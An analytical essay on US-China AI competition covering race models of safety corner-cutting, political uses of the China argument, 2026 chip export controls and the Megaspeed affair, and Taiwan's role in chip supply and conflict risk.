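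In practice governments often have only estimates of a rival's capabilities, and these may be badly wrong. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show how secrecy can lead a state to take risks because it wrongly thinks it is behind. The case fits their model only loosely, since the danger came more from the number of missiles than from skipped safety work. AI may be even easier to misjudge because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, it can't be counted the way missiles can.

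Emery-Xu and his colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs its own dangerous tests. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both take less care and the risk rises. AI development probably resembles this more than a race with a single risky launch, since companies in both countries already run powerful models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but a very hostile one that is close behind cuts corners. A modest improvement in relations could therefore matter a great deal if hostility is near the level at which a close laggard starts cutting corners, but would otherwise have little effect.

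All these models assume that safety work slows development and that the competitors believe the danger is real. A government that thinks no disaster will happen has no reason to take precautions, with or without a rival. A company whose customers refuse to use unreliable AI systems may test them thoroughly even during a race. The models show when rivalry could make developers rush, but finding out whether it has done so requires examining particular decisions.

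### When Americans cited China against safety rules

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the Chinese model R1 showed the president had been right, because the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would hold back its own. But Transformer notes that DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal. The model is therefore very unlikely to have caused the repeal, though it may have made it easier to defend.

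Companies made the same argument that year. Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission to the government's AI Action Plan, in which OpenAI used competition with China to justify every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. Mark Zuckerberg had made a similar argument about facial recognition in the Senate in 2018. If companies use this argument against very different rules over many years, it is weak evidence of why they oppose any particular one.

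The best-documented case is from May 2026. The White House had invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, but cancelled about three hours before the ceremony. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reported his concern that the order could shrink the American lead over China. The order was mild. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft that let companies choose whether to have the government examine their most advanced models before release, and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

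Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". That was his stated reason, but Frazier and Rozenshtein also report others. Sacks, who had left his post, phoned the president that morning, and one official said the call derailed the order. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and hand China the lead. Another source said that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks's motives are hard to separate too. According to Fortune (2026), he believed that any federal regulation would hurt innovation and American technology companies, and he also saw a potentially existential race with China. Someone with these beliefs would probably have opposed the order even if China had no AI industry.

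Twelve days later, Trump signed a similar order without a ceremony. It gave the government up to 30 days to review a model, whereas Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed a 90-day window. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that it was not immediately clear how much the two texts differed. The American lead can't have changed much in 12 days, so fear of losing it was not enough to prevent a review. That fear may have helped shorten the review, though the White House gave another reason, saying that oversight of all new models would harm free speech and innovation.

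In September Trump answered Amodei's call for a slowdown with the same argument about China. He said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also blamed "negative forces" for warning about things that would not happen. If he believes that, he has a reason unrelated to China to refuse a slowdown. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) similarly reported that Trump and his allies dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a middle position. He wanted some safety measures, as long as the United States kept its edge over China.

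In these cases, people who had other reasons to oppose a rule at least found China a useful argument. The argument may also have persuaded some who were undecided, which would make it a cause as well. But none of the cases shows a developer shortening its tests because of a Chinese competitor, which is what the race model describes. Weakening a rule reduces testing only if companies would test less than the original rule required once they were free to do so.

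OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The clause does not mention China, and a release by an American competitor could also trigger it.

### When safety rules tightened despite the rivalry

American AI safety rules became stricter in the second half of 2026 even though the rivalry with China continued, which suggests that fear of China was not the main influence on them. In a voluntary agreement with the White House in September, the companies committed to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the agreement as a continuation of self-regulation. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model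 safety’* that the companies were to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Congress was considering three much stronger bills, which would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also allow limits on how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, though most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. None of the three had become law.

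These steps followed a year of alarming events, including the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. These events may have outweighed the fear of China. Without the rivalry, the government might have acted sooner or made the commitments compulsory.

Rivalry can also be a reason for caution. Trump justified the reviews in his June order by the need to protect national security, critical infrastructure and the government's own networks, a need that is more pressing for a government that expects foreign cyberattacks. In China, Alibaba banned Claude as a precaution against an American product. But this caution is mostly about what an enemy could do with a model. The White House stressed that the June order did not cover all new models, and a review of a model's hacking skills could easily miss that it pursues aims of its own. Rivalry might therefore lead to more security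 testing but leave less time for research on misalignment.

There is less evidence from inside China. A participant at the 2025 Shanghai meeting said that American talk of a race had made it harder to argue for safety measures, but this describes the debate and does not show that policy changed. To show an effect on policy, researchers would need to find a particular Chinese rule that officials weakened or dropped, and records of why they did it.

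### Measuring the effect

The outside auditors could collect records of testing times and managers' reasons for cutting them, which would help separate the effects of foreign and domestic competition. They could also estimate how many days each cut saved. If skipping two weeks of tests brings a release forward by only a day, because other work is holding it up, the company gains little by skipping them and the race model applies less well. Comparing products within one company would also help. If managers shorten tests only for products with a close Chinese competitor, domestic competition is a less likely explanation.

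Researchers could measure enmity by asking officials and executives in both countries what risk of disaster they would accept to prevent a rival from safely winning. In the model, someone who would accept a risk of up to 30% has an enmity of 0.3. Researchers would have to ask in private, and people might still exaggerate or play down their fears. Asking the same people before and after a summit would show whether warmer relations change how they feel about losing. To study government decisions, researchers could compare the May draft with the June order clause by clause and find out who asked for each change. This would show whether concern about China altered the text or only the speeches about it.

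## Do chip export controls lower or raise the danger?

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries, or require a licence for it. American controls on AI chips probably affect both quantities that determine the leader's safety in the race model. They limit the compute Chinese developers can get, which should lengthen the American lead. They also convince many people in China that the United States wants to hold their country back, which should increase enmity.

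In that model, when both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by enmity. Controls therefore make the leader more careful only if they increase its lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Nobody has measured either increase, but there is some evidence from four years of controls.

### How the controls developed

| Date | American measure |
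|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of tools for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing, which the Trump administration declines to enforce |
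| April to August 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, then lets sales resume |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres |

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the long-term trend in export controls as expansion "albeit in fits and starts" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The decision on the H200 was the largest step in the other direction. American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit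 numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's.

Several of the revisions closed loopholes in earlier rules. Nvidia had designed chips that fell just under the first limits, so the government changed the limits. Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy, because the controls covered shipments but not remote use from another country. The House passed a bill to close this loophole, but the administration acted before the Senate did.

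### The rule on remote access

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia. It took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to certain companies. These have their headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s. That is enough for serious research but far too little to train a frontier model, for which companies use tens of thousands of chips or more. Officials will judge applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.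 Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one big cluster over several buildings. A Chinese company could still rent just under the limit from each of ten unconnected operators. It would then have about 7,600 H200s, but would struggle to train one large model on them. They would be more useful for running models it had already trained.

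The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), American companies operating there are exempt if they file monthly reports. The government may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Other provisions tighten checks on factories that make chips for designers in restricted countries and formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal removes export controls, never enforced, on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The administration was therefore tightening controls on the chips used to build models while dropping a control on exporting the trained models themselves.

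The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the official justification on military grounds, arguing that this much compute can train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, whose officials had been arguing with the Commerce Department about a company called Megaspeed.

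### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. American officials suspect that it also sent Nvidia chips to China, which would have broken the older rules. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the government's account of the case. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

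The amounts are large but uncertain. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. *A $4 Billion Chip Trail To China Triggers Cabinet Showdown Over Nvidia* (Prior, 2026) values the chips that may have gone towards China at more than $4 billion. Assuming $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $4 billion would buy 100,000 chips, more than 130 times the new limit on rented compute. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) reports that there were no public charges as of 1 December and that most of the story came from unnamed officials.

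Unnamed sources told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war with China. That reported reason for the delay matters more here than the number of chips. At a White House meeting after the midterm elections, Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, the government's blacklist of foreign companies. On 16 November, Trump said Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

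If the sources are right, Washington enforced the controls less strictly because it wanted good relations with China. This makes the effects of controls harder to study. If Washington tends to relax them when relations are good, a calm year with weak controls doesn't show that weak controls caused the calm.

### China's countermeasures

China's strongest reply has been to restrict minerals that American manufacturers need. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military and semiconductor uses. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October 2025 it added five more and claimed control over some foreign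 products that contain Chinese rare earths. Only the 2024 ban followed closely on a new chip rule, so China's mineral controls were not all responses to the chip dispute.

After trade talks, China suspended the October 2025 measures and the 2024 ban for a year but kept the April 2025 licensing requirements in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains. On 9 November 2026, China extended the suspension of the October measures by two months, to 10 January 2027.

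China has also begun to restrict its own AI exports. The draft it published on 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its export-control catalogue. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve the armed forces or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy models abroad if the models contain restricted technology, but foreigners could still use them over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

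The draft is probably not a countermeasure. It came a month before the American rule on remote access, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes it as routine and not directed at any country. China also has its own reasons to protect its technology, some of which is now valuable enough to steal. The draft could still hinder safety work, because a foreign laboratory might need Beijing's permission to test a restricted Chinese model on its own computers. The exemption for technology that is already public should leave most published research unaffected, though.

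The most surprising response is that Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips, even though the United States was willing to sell them. Chinese regulators had discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, so the weak demand may reflect official pressure as well as fear of another cut-off.

### Have the controls widened the American lead?

Supporters of controls can point to a large American advantage in compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's known AI clusters and China about 15%. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His statement is useful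 because he had no obvious reason to flatter American policy.

The effect of the controls is the difference between the present gap, which these figures describe, and the gap that would exist without them. American companies would probably have more chips even without the controls, because they spend far more on data centres than Chinese companies do. The American lead in model quality is still a matter of months. The controls might account for most of that lead, or Chinese companies might have made up for the controls with better algorithms, distillation, and rented or smuggled chips.

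Smuggling is especially hard to measure. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the median is right, the number of chips smuggled that year was of the same order of magnitude as Huawei's entire output in 2025, and Nvidia's chips were generally better than Huawei's. Such a wide range is a reason to be cautious about any claim that the controls have failed or succeeded.

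Compute may matter more in future than it has so far. When AI systems do most AI research, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers, and rivals can't distil research that nobody has released. This is a good argument for controls, provided that American companies use some of the extra lead to work on safety.

### Do they keep compute from military users?

The military argument for controls is that having less compute should make it harder for the Chinese armed forces to build AI for weapons, cyberattacks or surveillance, whichever country is ahead. But many military uses need far fewer chips than training a frontier model does. The armed forces could run a freely available Chinese model on a few hundred chips, and they would probably get priority for China's domestic supply. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes universities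 that obtained Nvidia chips despite being on an American blacklist. Controls are therefore more likely to slow large commercial developers, which need chips in bulk, than a determined military laboratory. They might still limit the armed forces indirectly, by delaying the commercial models that military systems rely on.

### Have they made China more hostile or more independent?

The evidence that controls increase enmity consists mostly of official statements. After the November rule, China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The *Qiushi* essay named export controls as a cause of distrust. Governments also complain to get concessions, so we can't infer from these statements how much worse Chinese leaders now think an American victory would be. The mineral ban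 of December 2024 is better evidence, because it imposed costs on Chinese exporters too.

Export controls have probably sped up the Chinese chip industry, but they did not create its goal of self-reliance, which Xi was already calling for in 2018. The controls gave the industry a guaranteed market, because Chinese companies that could no longer buy the best Nvidia chips had to consider Huawei's. However, the limits on chipmaking tools make it harder for Huawei to meet that demand. The tool controls seem to have had the stronger effect on output so far, since Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's. Congress is considering bills that would press the Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important tools, to match American restrictions.

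A separate Chinese chip industry could raise the risk regardless of its effect on the US lead in AI. While China buys American chips, the United States can threaten to stop selling them, and both countries would lose business in a conflict. China's dependence on chips made in Taiwan may also give it a reason not to disrupt production there. An agreement to limit frontier training would be easier to verify if most of the world's AI chips came from one company with sales records. If Huawei eventually supplies China's largest data centres, foreign inspectors will know much less about how many chips to look for.

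Some Americans have wanted to sell China good but not leading chips, so that its developers would remain dependent on American technology. A serious problem for this idea is that, after the United States had shown it could cut off supply, its offer to resume sales brought few orders for the H200. The damage to interdependence may therefore be hard to undo. Keeping the present controls may also reduce interdependence less than critics fear, because much of it has already gone.

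### The controls and the Shenzhen summit

The events of November 2026 are a rough natural test of whether controls harm talks. On 17 November, two days before the summit, China's Commerce Ministry said that the new American rule departed from the two presidents' consensus. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The two leaders still met as planned and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese summary of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI.

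China also did not retaliate in the days that followed. Its suspension of the 2024 mineral ban was due to end on 27 November, so it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Instead it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ban on sales to American military users remained in force throughout.

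Even a significant new chip control, announced days before a summit, did not stop the two governments from reaching a modest agreement, as they had in September with the incident channel.

But the test is weak evidence about harder agreements. Keeping humans in military decisions doesn't require either government to give up chips, money or speed, and Biden and Xi had already affirmed something similar for nuclear weapons. Without the rule, the leaders might have agreed on more at Shenzhen, such as exchanging test results, but there is no way to check. Officials usually settle most of a summit in advance, so three days was also very little time for a new dispute to change the outcome. The rule's 90-day grace period delays its full effect until after the current trade truce ends on 10 January.

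China also had reasons for restraint that were unrelated to AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), thought Beijing blamed the rule on divisions within the American government and saw Trump as its best hope of stopping a "spiral of additional export controls". If she is right, the controls gave Xi a reason to be friendlier, which would be a sign of American leverage but not of trust. His friendliness would also depend partly on Beijing's belief that Trump can hold back the rest of his government, and it could end if there were more controls or evidence that Trump had fully supported this one.

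The mineral suspensions are an early test of whether controls and talks can coexist. If China lets them lapse in January over the chip rule, the calm in November was only a delay. If it extends them again while American officials refuse licences to large data centres, the case for coexistence will be much stronger.

### Should chips be on the table in safety talks?

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI dialogue, and McGuire thinks tighter controls are compatible with cooperation on safety. The events of 2026 mostly support them on incident warnings and statements of principle. Both countries want these anyway, and if the United States traded chips for them, China would have a reason to withhold the next warning until it got more chips. A dispute over chips could then shut down the incident channel just when someone needed it.

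China could also take back a promise to test models more easily than the United States could take back chips, which would stay in China for years once delivered. And since Chinese companies have shown little interest in the H200, Beijing would probably be more impressed by access to Nvidia's best chips or to advanced chipmaking tools, which would shorten the American lead far more than the H200 would.

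Those who defend the controls as a source of leverage, however, have to be willing to trade them for something. The United States can threaten to tighten the controls, but if it will never relax them, it has nothing to offer China in return for a real concession. It has already relaxed them once, for the H200, and asked for a share of Nvidia's revenue in return. It is odd to ease controls for money and then insist that safety is too sensitive to bargain over.

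The two governments would find it hard to negotiate joint limits on frontier AI development without discussing chips. They would have to agree on how much compute each country may use for training, and inspectors would have to count chips to enforce the limits. China would be unlikely to accept a limit while American export controls already kept it well below that limit.

Rented compute might be the safest thing to offer. If a Chinese company trains a model in a Malaysian data centre under an American licence, the chips remain outside China, and the operator can cut off access if the company breaks its commitments. The November rule already allows case-by-case decisions, so officials could require outside safety testing as a licence condition without changing the law. Beijing might refuse, since its companies would depend on American permission, which Xi wants them to do without. But the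 United States would lose little by making the offer, and a few Chinese developers short of compute might accept even if their government was unenthusiastic.

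## What Taiwan adds to the risk

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The United States does not recognise Taiwan as a country, but it sells Taiwan weapons and leaves open whether it would fight for the island. The dispute began in 1949 and now affects all four pathways to an AI catastrophe. A crisis over Taiwan could start a war between the United States and China, and the fear of such a war gives both a reason to race to develop AI. A crisis would also give each government a motive to use AI for cyberattacks and propaganda, and could stop officials from warning each other about a misaligned system.

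### How much of the chip supply depends on Taiwan

Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to a March briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2026). Lower figures usually use a looser definition of "advanced". The market research firm TrendForce counts everything from the 16/14-nanometre generation onwards, which includes designs about a decade old. By that definition, Taiwan had 68% of world capacity in 2023, Semiconductor Digest reported. The higher figure is the better guide for AI chips because they use newer technology.

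TSMC's foreign plants have changed this less than the sums involved suggest. On 4 December 2026 the company broke ground on its fifth factory near Phoenix, Arizona, and added $100 billion to the $265 billion it had already promised to invest in the United States (Deutscher 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). The first Arizona factory has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024. The second should produce more advanced 3-nanometre chips in large numbers from the second half of 2027, according to TrendForce.

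Once every announced plant is open, Arizona should have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. That will take years, and Lien Hsien-ming, a Taiwanese economist quoted in IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026), thought less than 15% of the company's most advanced production would be in the United States by 2029. TSMC has promised more money since he said this in January, but its first Arizona factory took about four years from announcement to production, so the new plants will probably open too late to change his figure much.

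AI chips also need advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. TSMC wants to offer this in Arizona before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Until then, many AI processors made in Arizona may have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging.

TSMC's first factory in Japan began mass production at the end of 2024, and Semafor reported in December 2025 that a new one there would make more advanced chips than originally planned. A joint factory in Dresden, Germany, will mainly serve carmakers and industry. SemiMedia reported a forecast that contract chipmaking capacity would grow by 8.4% a year in the United States and 2.8% a year in Taiwan from 2025 to 2029. But Taiwan had 46% of the world's capacity in 2023, and the United States had 6%. If those shares still roughly hold,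 Taiwan would add more than twice as much capacity as the United States over the four years.

### What a blockade or war would do to AI

A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip production without damaging any factories, because the island imports nearly all its energy. Existing data centres would keep running, so at first the blockade would slow the growth of both countries' compute rather than reduce it. Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15, roughly the proportions Epoch AI estimated for 2025. If new American supply stopped completely and China still made 5 units a year at home, the American advantage would fall from 5:1 to 3:1 in two years, and China would need 12 years to catch up. In practice, Arizona would supply some chips, and Chinese factories would struggle without foreign tools and spare parts.

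A shortage of chips would slow frontier AI, but the delay would probably do little to help researchers working on misalignment. Governments at war would want the remaining compute for their armed forces, developers could still improve their algorithms, and nobody would have much patience for safety tests.

Official talks on AI would probably end early in a crisis, perhaps before any fighting. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* notes that in 2022 China withdrew from climate negotiations with the United States in protest at American actions over Taiwan. In July 2024 China suspended talks on arms control because of American arms sales to the island. Still, Xi and Biden agreed on their statement on nuclear weapons four months later, so a protest over Taiwan does not always stop all cooperation on shared dangers.

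The next test could be a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that includes missiles, air defences and anti-drone weapons. Congress approved it in January 2026, but by mid-November Trump, who has called it a possible "negotiating chip", had still not done so, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). If he approves the sale, China may cancel the AI dialogue in response. If he withholds it to protect the dialogue, Taiwan will be easier to attack.

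Preparing for a war over Taiwan also gives armed forces a reason to use AI before they have tested it properly. In 2023 the Pentagon began the Replicator programme to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. It aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years but reportedly delivered hundreds. Peacetime budgets and procedures can evidently hold back such plans, but many of these restraints would weaken in a war. Jamming around Taiwan would add to the pressure to rely on AI, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator is useful only if it can choose its own targets.

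### Could AI make either side act sooner?

A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power may think it has a last chance to act over Taiwan. The same reasoning could motivate a preventive attack on a rival's AI project, but China already wants Taiwan for other reasons.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese leaders value control of Taiwan at 100 and expect a war to cost them 40. If they see a 50% chance of success, attacking is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10, compared with 0 for leaving things as they are. What they do then depends on what they expect later:

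- If they think American AI will cut their chance of success to 20% within five years, an attack at that point would be worth −20. They have to attack now or give up the idea.
- If they think their own AI and drones will raise the chance to 70%, an attack in five years would be worth 30, so they have a good reason to wait.

If Chinese leaders would lose 60 from a war instead of 40, attacking now is worth −10, however much they fear American AI. Belief in powerful AI is therefore most dangerous when leaders already think they could win with bearable losses. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest, which suggests that this belief is not yet pushing Beijing to hurry.

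American officials might also rush weapons or troops to Taiwan if they thought China's AI would soon make the island indefensible. Chinese leaders could then conclude that they were losing their chance to take Taiwan, even if they had never thought much about AI.

### Does dependence on Taiwan's chips prevent war?

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry their "silicon shield". The term covers two claims. One is that China won't attack because it would lose chips it needs. The other is that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too, and that China knows this.

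The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) makes a good case that enormous joint investments in AI chips tie American interests more closely to Taiwan's and could strengthen the shield. Under a trade agreement signed in January, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit. But much of this money pays for factories in America. As they open, a war over Taiwan will do the United States less harm, which gives it less reason to prevent one. The Stimson Center doubts that the new factories will greatly reduce Taiwan's strategic advantages, since most advanced chips will still come from the island for the foreseeable future.

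The opposite argument is that China would lose less of its AI industry than the US if TSMC's factories stopped, because export controls already keep the best AI chips out of China, while American companies would lose their main supplier. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt, which supports this argument indirectly, since Taiwan is the obvious place to interrupt it.

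The shield therefore depends on how much more China would lose without Taiwanese chips than it would gain by depriving the United States of them. If the loss is 20 and the gain is 5, in the same invented units as before, the chips make an attack 15 units less attractive. If export controls reduce the loss to 8 and a close AI race raises the gain to 15, the chips make an attack 7 units more attractive.

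China would probably still lose a lot by invading Taiwan, because its manufacturers buy many Taiwanese chips that export rules allow. Capturing the chip factories would not make up for that loss. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. An attacker could realistically hope only to keep others from using them.

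History can't settle whether Taiwan's chip industry makes a Chinese attack more or less likely. China did not invade between 1949 and TSMC's founding in 1987, so something other than chips can keep the peace. China's claim to Taiwan also predates TSMC, which suggests that chips are not the main reason it might attack either. They could still matter to leaders who were otherwise undecided. For those leaders, tighter chip controls probably make losing access to Taiwan's chips less of a deterrent, while the US should keep a strong reason to defend Taiwan until TSMC's Arizona plants are producing in volume, around 2030.

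### Taiwan at the three summits of 2026

Xi raised Taiwan at all three of his meetings with Trump that year. In Beijing in May he called it the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Trump said he had listened without commenting (Madhani, Weissert and Mistreanu, 2026, *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties*). The two men also discussed the pending arms sale to Taiwan. Analysts thought this discussion might violate the Six Assurances, nonbinding American principles from 1982. One of them is that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to Taiwan. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American policy was unchanged. DW reported that Trump afterwards told Fox News he did not want anyone declaring independence because they had American backing.

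In Washington in September, Xi asked the United States to oppose Taiwanese independence and handle the question with caution, to "lay a solid foundation" for strategic cooperation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan, as Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported. In Shenzhen in November, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

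"Does not support" is long-standing American wording and is weaker than the "opposing" that Xi had requested in September, so even by the Chinese account Trump conceded little in words. The delay to the arms package is a more practical concession, if he meant it as one. Xi's remark about a foundation matters more for AI, because it suggests that Beijing sees calm over Taiwan as a condition for cooperating on other subjects. The calm also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Ng reported that Trump assured Xi there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge.

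### How likely is a blockade or invasion?

China patrols the air and sea around Taiwan every day and regularly holds large drills there, as ABC News reported in November. Taiwan's Defence Ministry recorded one Chinese sortie between 18 and 19 November, but Xi was hosting Trump and other leaders in Shenzhen at the time, so the low count is weak evidence about China's plans.

China's military capabilities have clearly grown. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taiwan* (2025) concluded that new amphibious assault ships, mobile piers and constant military activity near Taiwan had made China better able to blockade or invade the island with little warning. William Burns, then CIA director, said in 2023 that Xi had told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade.

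80,000 Hours' profile puts the chance of "some kind of war between great powers before 2050" at about one in three. Spread evenly over 30 years, that is about 1.3% a year, or 13% over a decade, which is somewhat below the historical rate of about two such wars per century. The estimate includes wars unrelated to Taiwan, such as one between the United States and Russia, but excludes a blockade or invasion of Taiwan in which the United States does not fight. The chance of a conflict over Taiwan could therefore be higher or lower than one in three.

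Forecasts about Taiwan depend just as much on how the question is worded. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an invasion in some period and a 10% chance of a blockade without one, and that the United States would fight in half of these cases. Then the chance of an invasion is 10%, the chance of either event is 20%, and the chance of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan is 10%. The 20% figure is the most relevant to the AI chip supply and the official talks, since a blockade could stop both without any fighting. For forecasting compute, a more specific question would be more useful, such as whether TSMC's exports will stop for at least 30 days.

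### Separating the effects of AI and Taiwan

A slower AI race might ease tensions over Taiwan, because Chinese leaders would have less reason to fear that time was running out. Easing those tensions might also slow the race, because neither country would need AI so urgently for a war. If both happen in the same year, it will be hard to tell which caused the other, or whether good relations between the presidents caused both.

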